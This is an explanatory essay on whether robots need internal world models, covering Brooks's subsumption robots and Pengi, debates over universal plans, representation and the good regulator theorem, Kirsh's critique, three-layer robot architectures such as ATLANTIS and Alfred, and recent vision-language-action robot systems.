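Pattie Maes and Brooks programmed an early six-legged robot to learn when to move its legs. Each leg had its own behaviors, which monitored what the others were doing, and a switch on the robot's belly provided negative feedback. The robot flailed at first, but after about 20 trials per leg, or a minute or two in all, it settled into a tripod gait, in which the legs move in alternating groups of three. Brooks treats this as learning how behaviors should interact. The programmers supplied the behaviors, and he says that attempts to get robots to learn new ones had failed.

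### Chasing things without identifying them

Tom and Jerry were two identical toy cars used to test how little computing the approach needs. Each had three infrared sensors at the front and one at the back, and each sensor produced a single bit, on or off. All three layers of the program fitted on one chip with 256 logic gates. Brooks reports that the program could run at a few hundred steps per second, which is slow even by the standards of the time.

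The cars' bottom two layers worked much like Allen's, one avoiding obstacles and the other making the car wander. The third detected moving objects and drove toward them, suppressing the wandering as it did. When a car chased something, the bottom layer still stopped it before it made contact, so it followed at a short distance. No layer contained an instruction to keep that distance, which resulted from one layer approaching and another halting. Neither layer had any information about the other.

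A robot with cameras could follow things in a similar way. Ian Horswill and Brooks gave it two unreliable vision routines. One tracked a patch in the image and often lost it, and the other detected movement but produced many false signals while the robot was moving. The robot switched between them whenever one failed, and it reliably followed a black trash can on a string, a pink plastic flamingo and a grey notebook on a grey carpet. The program worked to keep some patch in a fixed place in the image and had no representation of an identifiable object.

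Philip Agre and David Chapman's program Pengi (1987) played a video game in which bees chase the player's penguin around a maze of ice blocks. Pengi represented "the bee that is chasing me now", whereas a traditional program would give each bee a symbol, such as Bee-27, and keep track of which was which. Agre and Chapman called representations like Pengi's deictic because, like the words "this" and "here", they pick something out by its relation to whoever is using them.

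Brooks explains that it doesn't matter whether the bee chasing the penguin now is the one that was chasing it two minutes ago, because the right response is the same. Pengi therefore does not have to recognize each bee again after it has been out of view. A system would still have to do this if its task depended on identity. For example, a robot that had to return a can to the person who handed it over could not rely on "the person in front of me now", because that might be someone else.

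Pengi was a program in a simulated game, without real sensors or motors. Brooks argues in the same paper that only physical robots can validate ideas like these, because researchers can deceive themselves with simulations. By that standard, Pengi illustrates the idea, but the robot that chased the flamingo is better evidence for it.

### The larger hypothesis

By 1991, Brooks had extended his claim to people. Some colleagues suggested that he was exaggerating for effect and that he privately accepted that a robot would need a traditional reasoning system on top of its reactive layers. Brooks replied that he believed the new approach could "cover the whole story", including human intelligence. He thought that combining the two approaches improved performance a little through the reactive layers but only postponed the problems of the reasoning system.

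Brooks argues partly from evolution. He dates single cells to about 3.5 billion years ago, insects to 450 million years ago, and writing to less than 5,000 years ago. He infers that reasoning and language are fairly simple once a creature can move around and sense its surroundings well enough to survive. He also considers the opposite reading, that symbols were the key invention because progress sped up once they appeared. He replies that robots built around symbols had performed worse than robots built his way.

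That answer relies heavily on a few robots from the 1980s. The time evolution took is also an uncertain guide to difficulty. A step might have taken a long time because it was hard, or because nothing favored it until other conditions were in place.

A second argument is that people plan much less than they suppose. Agre and Chapman held that daily life is mostly routine activity in a fairly benign world and involves little problem-solving. Brooks adds evidence that people are poor at observing their own thinking. When surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of a patient's brain, experimenters can show something to one half alone. The other half tends to invent an explanation for what the patient does, and apparently believes it. If introspection is this unreliable, the feeling of consulting an inner model is weak evidence that one exists. It isn't evidence against one either,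 and Brooks warns that for now neither side can claim its approach is necessary.

The obvious objection to Brooks's robots is that there are many things they can't do. He replies that nobody dismisses a medical program because it can't climb mountains, and that it is unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it doesn't play chess. He also warns against testing robots on obscure puzzles, since the machinery for solving them makes a robot more complicated and less robust in ordinary situations.

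This is a good defense of building simple robots first. It does little to support the larger hypothesis, because anyone who claims to have found the basis of all intelligence must eventually account for chess. Brooks acknowledges this difficulty, asking, "How can we have it both ways?" He asks for more time because advocates of symbolic AI have already had plenty of it.

His 1990 list of unsolved problems gives an idea of how much time he might need. It includes how to get more than about a dozen behaviors to cooperate productively, and how to merge information from several senses when a task requires it. Herbert had over 40 behaviors, but it avoided much of the first problem because they were ranked in a fixed order and did not communicate with each other. In 1991 he wrote that nobody could yet say whether the approach would scale to arbitrarily complex systems, and that the same was true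 of traditional methods.

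## The case that the robots contained models after all

Herbert's rules for getting home worked because their designer knew the layout of the building. A critic could say that this knowledge was a model, which stayed in the designer's head while the robot followed rules based on it. Other critics looked for a model in the robots' own circuits. Control theorists proved theorems that seem to imply that any machine that does its job well must contain a model.

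### Working out the answers in advance

Marcel Schoppers wrote a program to do the designer's work, so his system shows most clearly what that work involves. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987), he pointed out that reactive robots had so far been programmed by hand, and proposed generating their reactions automatically in a "universal plan". Unlike an ordinary plan, which lists the steps from one starting situation to a goal, a universal plan gives an action for every situation the robot might be in.

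In his test problem, a robot arm has to build a tower of three blocks, with A on B and B on C. A baby at the table knocks over towers, snatches blocks from the robot's hand and throws blocks at it. Schoppers's patent *Automated Plan Synthesizer and Plan Execution Method*, which covers a later version of the program, explains how it prepares for this:

1. A programmer describes each action by its results and the conditions it needs.
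2. The planner looks for an action that puts A on B. Lowering the arm will do it, provided that B is clear, the hand is holding A and the hand is over B.
3. Each of these conditions becomes a subgoal, and the planner finds an action for it in the same way. This produces a tree of goals and actions.
4. The planner also works out which goals have to come first. For instance, B must go onto C before A goes onto B, because the hand can lift only one block at a time.

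The planner works back from its goal, much as STRIPS does, but it assumes no particular starting situation and finishes before the robot moves. The robot then reads its sensors, goes down the resulting tree of subgoals to one it can achieve now, acts, and reads its sensors again. If a baby takes block A and drops it on the table, "holding A" is false at the next reading, so the robot picks A up again without needing a special routine for that case.

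Schoppers's planner has a world model, since it can work out what each action would do. The robot uses the planner's conclusions without predicting anything itself. The tree still pairs each action with its intended result, so another program could read predictions from it. According to this criticism, Brooks and Connell did by hand what the planner did automatically, and their robots used the stored results.

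Ginsberg (1989) argued in *Universal Planning* that a robot would usually have to store far too many responses. He treated a universal plan as a table with an action for each situation, and supposed that the robot has *n* sensors that each give a yes or a no. There are then 2ⁿ situations, so 20 sensors give 1,048,576. Even if the only choice in each situation is whether to act, the number of possible tables is 2 to the power of 1,048,576.

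A robot could save space by using a circuit to compute the table's entries, so Ginsberg counted circuits too. Each gate is one of 16 types and has two inputs, each of which can come from any of the *g* gates or *n* sensors. With *a* outputs, there are at most 16ᵍ × (g + n)²ᵍ⁺ᵃ circuits. For 20 sensors, one output and 1,000 gates, this limit is about 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰. That is a tiny fraction of the number of tables, so almost no table has a circuit that small.

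Setting the two counts equal gives about 31,000 gates for a typical table. A chip can easily hold that many, but the figure nearly doubles with each extra sensor and reaches about 15 billion for 40 sensors. The toy cars Tom and Jerry didn't have this problem because their four one-bit sensors had only 16 combinations of readings. Herbert had 30 infrared sensors, plus a laser and the sensors on its hand.

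One of Ginsberg's examples was a set of nine blocks that spell "fruitcake". They have more than 362,880 arrangements, and a table needs an entry for each. He also used Schoppers's example of the baby. A person whose block keeps disappearing might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the best choice could depend on whose baby it is. Ginsberg concluded that a machine has "to look, to think, and only then to leap".

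He made an exception for activities that need little thought. He accepted that an approximately correct table could be good enough for walking or for a video game like Pengi's, so his argument doesn't count against Genghis.

### Why a small circuit can be enough

The counting argument is about typical tables, but the tables that robots need may be far from typical. Schoppers replied in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989) that his plans store reactions for whole classes of situations. They use more memory so that the robot can respond sooner, a trade he thought worthwhile.

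In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) later attributed the size of Ginsberg's estimate to the assumption that the sensors are independent, so that every combination of readings can occur. In a world of blocks, though, if A is on B then B can't be on A. He calculated that *N* blocks have roughly Nᴺ arrangements, while his universal plans grow only as N³. For nine blocks, that is about 387 million against 729, ignoring constant factors. The plans stay small because they contain variables that the robot fills in as it acts, so a single rule for clearing a block, for example, can serve for every block.

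David Chapman, who had built Pengi with Philip Agre, argued in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) that Ginsberg's count would equally prove vision impossible, since an arbitrary function of an image's pixels would also need an enormous circuit. He then took a day to write Blockhead, a program that copies any stack of lettered blocks and can therefore spell "fruitcake". Its control circuit had 152 gates, and he showed it working with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements.

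Blockhead's visual system has a few markers, which are pointers to places in the image. The control circuit can send a marker to a block with a given letter, move it up or down by the height of a block, or make it jump to the next object in some direction. It copies a stack like this:

1. One marker finds the bottom block of the stack to copy.
2. Another finds a block with the same letter.
3. A third climbs from there to the top of whatever is piled on that block. If anything is on it, Blockhead moves the top block to the table and checks again.
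4. Once the block is clear, Blockhead puts it on the new stack. The first marker moves up one block, and the process repeats until that marker is over empty space.

Blockhead treats everything on top of the block it needs as junk, so it never has to distinguish most of the 10⁵⁶ arrangements. Chapman says Blockhead has no world model and doesn't need one, because nearly everything in such a model would be irrelevant to its task.

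The 152 gates don't include the visual system, which got the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation. Ginsberg had already dismissed a solution by Nils Nilsson on related grounds, because it assumed sensors that could detect how much of the word was complete and which block to move first. Blockhead's visual operations are much more general, so I think the objection is weaker here. But the markers are internal state, which Ginsberg's definition of a universal plan excluded, so Chapman's demonstration that a small machine can do the task depended partly on giving it something Ginsberg's tables lacked.

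Structure doesn't always help this much. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Bäckström (1996) proved that no method can give every planning problem a universal plan that is small, fast and certain to reach the goal whenever the goal is reachable. Their proof assumes that the "polynomial hierarchy" does not collapse, a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. They also cite Bart Selman's proof that small universal plans can't always find the shortest solution, even with blocks. Blockhead doesn't look for the shortest solution, since it puts all the junk on the table.

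Jonsson and Bäckström add that the problem becomes easy if the plan is allowed to be either huge or slow. A huge table, arranged as a decision tree, gives each answer quickly. A small planner can instead work out a complete plan, output only its first action, and start again after each step. Both machines can give the same action in every situation, although only the planner makes predictions. A robot can therefore follow a universal plan with or without a world model.

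For robots that do run on stored answers, the criticism shows that somebody had a model, but not that the robot did. Similarly, whoever calculated a printed tide table needed a model of the tides, but the table can't be used to work out what would happen if the harbor were deeper. Good reflexes also don't always come from a model. Evolution produced the snail's reflexes without one, and Brooks could correct a layer by watching what the robot did.

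### Knowledge as correlation

A different criticism locates the model in the robot's internal states. Rosenschein's *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics* (1985) contrasted two accounts of what it means for a machine to know a fact. In the usual account, the machine stores or can derive a sentence that expresses the fact. In Rosenschein's own account, the situated-automata approach, knowledge is a relation between the machine's state and the state of its surroundings.

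A machine in a given state knows a fact if that fact holds in every situation in which the machine could be in that state. *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) showed that knowledge in this sense can obey S5, a standard logic of knowledge, without the machine storing any formulas.

Herbert had an infrared beam between its fingers. If only a solid object can break the beam, the "beam broken" state carries the information that an object is between the fingers, but not that the object is a can, because a pencil would also break the beam. In a building where only cans could get between the fingers, the same state of the same circuit would carry the information that the object was a can. The information a machine's state carries therefore depends partly on the machine's surroundings.

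This kind of knowledge can't be false, because a machine's state counts as knowing a fact only if the state never occurs when the fact is false. A machine also knows all the logical consequences of what it knows, without calculating any of them. By this definition, even a doorstop knows that two and two make four, because that is true in every situation.

The approach was a practical design method as well as a definition. An Oxford University overview, *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, explains that the designer specifies the machine in a logic of knowledge and compiles the specification into a digital circuit. The circuit has a provable limit on its response time and contains no symbolic expressions. As with Schoppers's planner, the explicit reasoning happens before the machine runs.

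Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon went further in *Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation* (1993), arguing that Brooks's robots and Pengi were symbol systems of the traditional kind. They defined a symbol as any pattern that denotes something, even if it doesn't look like a word or a formula, so Allen's repulsive force would easily qualify. In their account, sensors produce internal patterns that denote features of the surroundings, and these lead to other patterns that denote actions.

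The claim excludes very little, because if every signal between a sensor and a motor is a symbol, a thermostat is a symbol system too. Calling Allen a symbol system therefore does little to distinguish it from Shakey. Brooks resisted even weaker descriptions of his robots. Müller's *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* (2007) quotes him as saying that they at most pass a number from one process to another. Brooks thought such numbers were too unlike standard representations to count as representations, since they involved no variables, rules or choices.

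### The Watt governor

Philosophers used a much older machine, James Watt's governor for steam engines, to test whether correlation is enough for representation. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a metal ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and the arms rise, which partly closes the steam valve and slows the engine. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

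In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), Timothy van Gelder compared Watt's governor with an imaginary one that measures the speed, compares it with a target, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. The imaginary governor uses representations at every step, but van Gelder argued that Watt's does the same job without any.

Van Gelder denied that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed. He argued that correlation alone doesn't make something a representation, and that the correlation isn't exact. The arms take time to respond, so their angle corresponds to the speed only when the engine is running steadily. The rest of the time, the angle and the speed are changing each other. He thought that equations for this mutual influence explained the governor completely, and that talk of representation added nothing.

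William Bechtel argued in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that the Watt governor does contain a representation. The valve has to respond to the engine's speed, but the spinning arms move it. Their angle stands in for the speed, and the linkage uses the angle for that reason. An engineer who wanted to know why the arms are there would need this fact as well as the equations.

Bechtel's argument is the stronger one here, at least if an internal state counts as a representation because of how the system uses it. The engine gets louder as it speeds up, so the noise carries information about the speed, but it isn't a representation because nothing in the engine uses it. The machine does use the arms, so they count as a representation on this view, even though van Gelder is right that correlation isn't enough. The delay in the arms is a weak objection, because a representation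 can be out of date, as Shakey's list sometimes was.

Müller similarly distinguishes between carrying information about something and having the function of indicating it, using a joke from an Australian club. The club hung up a "weather rock" with a sign explaining that if the rock is wet, it is raining. The rock carries information about the weather, as any rock would, but a thermometer also has the function of indicating temperature, because somebody made it for that purpose. Some philosophers extend this to animals by appealing to evolution. On their view, a state in a frog's brain represents a fly if its biological role is to help the frog catch flies.

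By either test, Allen and Herbert had representations. Allen's repulsive force stood for nearby obstacles, and the robot steered by it for that reason. Müller concludes that Brooks's systems contain as much or as little representation as traditional AI, and that they differ mainly in lacking central control. He is right to stress control, but the systems also differ in how they can use their representations. STRIPS could use Shakey's list to work out the result of an action that the robot had not taken. Allen had no mechanism for using the repulsive force that way, and Watt's governor likewise has no means of working out what opening the valve would do.

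### What a good regulator must contain

Control theory seems to offer a much more direct argument. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper titled *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If the title's claim is true and Allen regulates its distance from obstacles well, then Allen must be a model of its surroundings, regardless of what Brooks says.

The theorem they proved is weaker than the title suggests. Suppose the weather can be freezing, cool or warm, and a heater keeps a room at 20 degrees by running on high, on low or not at all. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, as this heater does. The heater's setting also depends only on the weather, so the settings form a copy of the weather, possibly a simplified one in which several kinds of weather share a setting. In the theorem, "model" means only such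 a copy, which mathematicians call a homomorphic image.

If the heater has two identical burners and tosses a coin to choose between them, the room stays just as warm, but the weather no longer determines the setting. The heater is then a good regulator but not a model. Conant and Ashby exclude such cases as unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the proof therefore covers only some good regulators. John Baez and John Wentworth had already noticed this in blog posts.

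The stronger reading of the good regulator theorem has persisted anyway. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) introduces the theorem as the claim that effective controllers must internally model their environment. But the formal statement that follows covers only the simplest optimal regulators, and the paper notes that the original version assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state.

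A model in this sense is just a rule that assigns an action to each state of the system. "If the whisker touches something, turn left" could be one. If a single action works in every state, the simplest optimal regulator always takes that action, and its "model" has only one state. A table of reflexes can satisfy the theorem, so the theorem doesn't undermine Brooks's position.

### Cancelling a steady push

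In the 1970s, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a more demanding result, known as the internal model principle. They showed that if a controller for a linear system must cancel a disturbance completely, and keep doing so when the system's properties change slightly, it has to contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

For example, suppose a steady wind pushes a vehicle sideways with a force of 4. The controller measures how much of this force remains uncancelled and adds half of that amount to its own opposing push. Starting from zero, its outputs are 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, approaching 4. Once no uncancelled force remains, the controller adds nothing and keeps pushing with a force of 4. Engineers call this an integrator because it accumulates past errors.

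A controller with no memory can't fully cancel a constant disturbance. If the disturbance is 4 and the controller pushes with a force equal to whatever remains uncancelled, it settles at 2 and leaves 2. If it pushes with three times the remaining error, it settles at 3 and leaves 1. It can never remove the whole error, because with no error it would stop pushing.

The integrator's internal model is its tendency to keep the same value when there is no error, just as a steady wind keeps the same strength. If the wind grows by 1 at every step, the integrator ends up permanently 2 behind. To cancel a growing wind, the controller needs a second stored quantity that tracks the growth.

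Unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, this principle shows that some tasks require the right kind of state inside the machine. But the integrator models the wind, not the vehicle, and it can't compare possible pushes. The principle also applies only when the controller must cancel the disturbance completely. Allen only had to stay clear of obstacles, and a roughly correct push was enough for that.

### Beliefs in a thermostat

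Virgo and colleagues wanted a theorem that applies to every good regulator, including one that can't observe all of its surroundings. They describe an agent by its internal states, a rule that gives an action for each state, and a rule that updates the state after each sensor reading. An observer chooses a "good set" of acceptable conditions. The agent is a good regulator if, from at least one starting point, it and its surroundings stay in the good set forever.

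The observer then interprets each internal state as a belief, meaning a set of conditions that the surroundings might be in. After each action and reading, the new belief must include every condition that is still possible. It can include others, since the agent may forget details. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having such beliefs, with every belief satisfying the agent's goal.

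A thermostat is a simple example, using invented numbers. The good set is all room temperatures between 19 and 25 degrees. The room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat turns the heating off at 23 degrees and on at 20.

- If the heating comes on at 20 degrees, it is on at 20, 21 and 22. An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at one of those temperatures.
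- It is off at 23, 22 and 21, so "off" becomes the belief that the room is at one of these.
- While the heating is on, the next temperature must be 21, 22 or 23. A reading of 23 switches the thermostat to "off", and the belief attached to "off" includes 23, so the beliefs change as they should.

The beliefs are simply lists of the temperatures at which each state occurs. This is very close to Rosenschein and Kaelbling's definition of knowledge, but Virgo and colleagues insist that the beliefs depend on an observer, who decides what counts as the agent, what its goal is and how it achieves that goal. Another observer could make different choices and attribute different beliefs to the same machine.

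Whether a state counts as internal can depend on where the agent ends. When Herbert carries a can home, the can holds the robot's fingers apart. If the hand is part of the agent, the gap between the fingers is an internal state that lasts for the whole trip, and an observer could interpret it as a belief that the robot has a can. If the agent is only the electronics, the same gap is part of the surroundings, and the robot has to detect it again every few seconds.

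Some of these interpretations are trivial. A doorstop holds a door open without ever changing state, so under the theorem it can be interpreted as having a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues see little reason to take this belief seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue, and place many simple robots and simulated creatures in between. They don't yet have a way to measure where a machine falls in this range, and their proof covers only systems without randomness that change in discrete steps.

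Conant and Ashby had concluded that the only sensible way to design a regulator was to build a model first. Virgo and colleagues reject that conclusion, because a machine can satisfy their theorem without anyone having put a model into it. Under their result, Allen and Herbert have models only in the sense that an observer can consistently describe the robots as having beliefs. Schoppers's planner had a model in a much stronger sense, but it finished planning before the robot moved. None of these arguments shows that Brooks's robots contained a structure that could predict the results of their actions. In 2025, however, Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result about agents that can pursue many different goals.

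## The case that some tasks need a model and others do not

David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, thought that whether a creature needs a model depends on what it has to do. Theorems about good regulators, by contrast, apply to every task alike. Kirsh's *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (Kirsh, 1991) appeared in the same journal volume as Brooks's *Intelligence Without Representation*. He agreed with Brooks that a creature can do a surprising amount without reasoning, but he doubted that people can do 97 percent of what they do that way, the figure he attributed to Brooks.

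### What the situation can settle

Kirsh's example of a task that needs no lookahead is a jigsaw puzzle, which is visually difficult but needs little thought. A piece that fits now will still fit later, and placing it correctly never spoils another move, so the player doesn't have to work out consequences. A player who can't choose between five similar pieces can try one in the gap and see which corner is wrong.

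Kirsh calls this kind of activity situation-determined. It requires surroundings where the creature can tell what to do from the cues at its current position, and where no tempting action leads to a trap or dead end. Herbert's corridor was like this, since the robot could decide each turn from a compass reading and a doorway.

He then lists five kinds of activity that the present situation can't steer by itself:

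- dealing with other agents, because this often means predicting what they will do
- responding to things beyond the reach of the senses, such as a danger that has not yet arrived
- understanding a situation from a viewpoint other than one's own, as when following a new recipe or taking advice
- solving problems, such as rearranging a refrigerator to make room for a pot
- creating something, as in conversation or music, where the surroundings don't dictate the next step.

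Making tea for guests combines several of these. Simple reflexes may be enough for pouring and stirring, but someone first has to provide enough cups and water and load the tray so that it can be carried safely to the parlor.

A defender of Brooks could answer that a robot wouldn't need to count the guests, because it could carry one cup at a time to anyone who doesn't have one. This would work, but it would take many trips, and the robot might not discover until the fifth guest that there was only enough tea for four. Whether tea-making needs anticipation therefore depends partly on how well the robot has to do it and on which mistakes it can undo. Similarly, a robot could rearrange the contents of the refrigerator until the pot fitted. In wrapping a package, another of Kirsh's examples, mistakes are harder to undo once the paper has been cut.

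Kirsh was arguing for concepts, which are not the same as world models. A creature with the concept "red" can recognize what red things have in common and consider whether something else might be red too. Kirsh points out that people often think with concepts without using a detailed world model, for example when they recall a similar case. If you hear that a friend has broken both legs, you look for somebody on crutches and can recognize your friend from farther away. This takes memory and some general knowledge, but you don't have to work out the effects of your own actions. Some of Kirsh's five activities are therefore better evidence for memory or concepts than for a model that predicts the results of actions.

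One kind of choice Kirsh discusses comes closer to requiring prediction. A simple robot could open the refrigerator and choose what to consume based on its current hunger and thirst. Kirsh, however, would skip a nasty breakfast in exchange for a voucher for a five-course lunch. The voucher doesn't satisfy hunger now, so its value depends on a future meal. A builder could add a rule for vouchers, but Kirsh doubts that a fixed ranking can handle many desires that have to be weighed against each other.

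Recovering from failure raises a similar difficulty. When the usual adjustments don't fix a radio, a repairer reasons about what could have caused the fault. Different faults can produce the same symptom but need different repairs, so a robot that only responds to symptoms would try the same few fixes each time. A designer could store more fixes, but only for faults they had anticipated.

### Representation-hungry problems

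The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio gave a more compact definition in *Doing Without Representing?* (1994). They call a problem "representation-hungry" if it involves reasoning about things that are absent, nonexistent or counterfactual, or if it requires responding to a property whose physical signs are too varied and irregular for a simple detector.

Suppose someone in a hallway asks a robot whether a table would fit in a room upstairs. This problem has the first feature, because the robot can't see the room and the table is not in it, so no current sensor reading contains the answer.

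For the second case, suppose the robot has to collect everything in an office that belongs to Alice. Her coat, laptop and mug are all in plain view, but they don't share a color or shape, and an identical mug may belong to someone else. In both cases, the robot seems to need something inside it to stand in for what its sensors can't supply.

One reply is that the stand-in can be outside the robot. The robot could cut a string to the length of the table and take it upstairs. If Alice's things all had blue stickers, a color detector would be enough to collect them. Herbert used its can as a signal to go home. Kirsh also describes people marking a trail to tell where they have been, and says that animals can do this by scent.

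These aids reduce how much a robot has to store, but they don't always remove the need for knowledge. Someone has to know which things are Alice's before putting stickers on them. The string can be used to measure length, but not to tell whether the table would block the door. Kirsh adds that marking a trail is sometimes impractical. A traveler then has to remember the route in a form that doesn't depend on viewpoint, because every landmark looks different on the way back.

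Degenaar and Myin (2014) raise a different objection in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*. They argue that absent and abstract things can't settle whether cognition needs representations, because the answer depends on whether more basic forms of cognition need them. This is a reasonable objection to treating the upstairs room as decisive in a debate about what representations are. It matters less to someone building the robot, who still needs an answer before anyone carries the table upstairs.

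### Trouble with adding layers

Brooks had hoped to add layers to a working controller without changing the ones below. Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone tried this and reported the results in *Experiments with the Subsumption Architecture* (1991), which Gat quotes at length. They complained mainly that the layers were not separate enough. Higher layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so a small change to a low-level behavior, or to the vehicle itself, could force them to redesign the whole controller.

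Because of Allen's wiring, for example, a builder who doubled all of Feelforce's values to make the bottom layer more cautious would also change the behavior of Avoid, in the layer above, without touching Avoid itself.

Hartley and Pipitone also tried having behaviors communicate only through their effects on the world, as Connell had done with Herbert, whose stopped wheels served as a signal. They found this useful in only a few cases, because very similar states of the world could mean different things in different contexts. A robot that has only the current reading can't tell the contexts apart, but one that remembers what it was doing a moment ago may be able to.

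They also had trouble ranking the layers. Sometimes calling one behavior higher than another was artificial, and sometimes the lower one should have taken priority. *Cross Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture* notes that setting priorities among independent modules is difficult without hierarchy or sequencing, but that a central system for directing attention may miss dangers.

Gat thought Herbert marked the limit of what subsumption could do. He wrote in 1998 that no later subsumption robot had matched it, and that there was no record of Herbert completing a can retrieval flawlessly. This is hard to reconcile with Brooks's report of a complete run, unless that run included mistakes.

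This doesn't prove that Herbert needed a world model. A small robot called Tooth, completed in 1989, collected foam coffee cups and brought them to a light bulb. Its two simple processors each had about 2,000 bytes of memory. Its higher layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of overriding their results. Gat reports that Tooth and a similar outdoor robot ran many dozens of trials without failing, though he admits that Herbert's task, which involved finding cans by vision, was much more ambitious. Better connections between layers seem to have solved part of the problem without planning.

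Tooth's serious drawback was that changing its task required rewriting its program. According to Gat, this problem led at least three groups, working more or less independently, to very similar three-layer designs. Connell, who had programmed Herbert, developed one of these designs and used subsumption for its middle layer.

### Three layers and what they remember

Gat explains the three layers by the kind of internal state each keeps. The names below come from his own version, ATLANTIS, and the last column refers to Alfred, a robot he uses as a case study.

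| Layer | Internal state | Main job | What it did for Alfred in a maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | None, or state that soon expires | Connect sensors to motors in fast loops | Find and follow walls |
| Sequencer | Memory of the past | Choose which behavior to run, and respond when it fails | Record the turns the robot made |
| Deliberator | Predictions about the future | Run slow computations, such as planning | Locate the robot on a map and plan routes |

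The controller can keep a little state if that state expires after a fixed time. Alfred, like Allen, had a ring of twelve sonars and the same problem with walls vanishing from the readings. While following a wall, it rejected any reading much greater than the last known distance and turned back toward its last reliable heading. If it traveled more than two meters without a valid reading, it stopped.

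Gat also wanted controllers to detect their own failures so that another layer could respond. The robot Allen had no such failure detection and treated a stall the same as an arrival.

Alfred competed in two events at a robot contest in 1993. In the first, it had to leave a room full of furniture through one of three doors, without being told which one the organizers would open. It wandered for a minute to work out its position in the room, then went to the center and headed for one of the doors. If it had not escaped within a time limit, it tried the next door. This needed a record of which door it was trying but, as Gat says, no planning.

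The second event was to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. Alfred had an accurate map but no information about where on the map it was starting from. It handled this in stages:

1. The controller found a wall and followed it.
2. The sequencer recorded each turn.
3. The deliberator compared the sequence of turns with the shapes of the walls on the map, until only one place matched.
4. With its position known, Alfred searched the places where the pot might be and then traveled to the delivery point, using routes that the deliberator planned.

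Alfred came second in the first event and was the only robot to complete the second. Its sensors couldn't detect a coffeepot, so people had to tell it when one was nearby. One person wrote all the contest-specific code in three days, and the planner was a simple exhaustive search. Gat considered this simplicity a strength of the design because the lower layers already handled most of the difficulty of moving around.

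To get out of the room, Alfred only had to remember which doors it had tried, but to plan a route through the maze, it needed a map it could search. The contest is a small test, but it shows the difference between these two requirements, which arguments about Brooks often treat as one.

Gat does not divide the layers strictly by state. He gave the deliberator the job of matching past turns to a map because it involved a search, even though the job is not a prediction about the future. He also says the three layers come from experience with robots, not from a theory. Whether a computation counts as slow depends on how quickly the surroundings change, so a fast enough planner could run in the controller. That would essentially bring back Shakey's design, but Gat reports that nobody had built a planner that fast for realistic surroundings.

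Builders also disagreed about how to use the top layer. In the 3T architecture, which Bonasso, Firby and colleagues described in *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents* (1997) after eight years of development, the planner produces plans for the sequencer to carry out. In ATLANTIS, the sequencer is in control and calls the deliberator when needed. In both architectures, the robot has a model but doesn't consult it for every movement.

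### How robots work in 2025 and 2026

Many current robots have a similar division of labor, but they learn what earlier builders wrote by hand. The fast part is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the cup", and produces movements. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) traces these models from RT-1, which treated robot control as predicting a sequence of tokens, to RT-2, which added knowledge from images and text on the web. Later models such as π0 generate continuous movements.

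Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action*, call these policies "reactive execution models" and place them among low-level skills. That describes how builders use them, but these heavily trained networks are very different from Allen's eight-state modules and might contain predictions that nobody deliberately put there.

For longer tasks, builders often add a slower model that breaks the job into steps. XPENG (2026), a Chinese maker of cars and robots, announced an architecture with three systems. The lowest controls the body, the middle one is a VLA that responds in real time, and the slowest plans tasks and coordinates actions. These systems closely resemble Gat's three layers, although XPENG divides them by speed and function rather than by what each keeps in memory. We can't judge from a company announcement how much the slowest system helps.

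*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) addresses this more directly, covering short tasks, long multi-skill tasks, and tasks with indirect instructions, both in simulation and on real robots. Even a basic combination of a planner and a vision-language-action model (VLA) can do better than a VLA alone, and carefully designed combinations gain considerably more, especially on long tasks and those that require reasoning. These results suggest that removing the planner, the slower of the two parts, hurts performance.

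Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) compares two models directing the same VLA on long tasks. Planning failures were 25.5 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and 9 percent with GR-ER 1.5, a model specialized in reasoning about physical tasks. The paper concludes that improving the VLA makes movements more robust but is "insufficient for complex, long-horizon tasks". The comparison shows that the quality of the planner matters, but not that a robot needs a planner. The VLA could also do some of the planning itself, using a thinking mode that broke tasks into steps, though less well than the specialized model.

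Long tasks may not need a separate planner in principle. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* says that VLAs struggle with them because their training consists mainly of short segments of movement. A VLA trained on much longer recordings might need less help. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) finds direct prediction of actions effective for short or reactive tasks, and warns that a hierarchy with a slower planner makes real-time control harder. Another survey, *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), lists more than a dozen models and model families for the slower role, but treats each as a candidate whose value in a complete system has yet to be shown.

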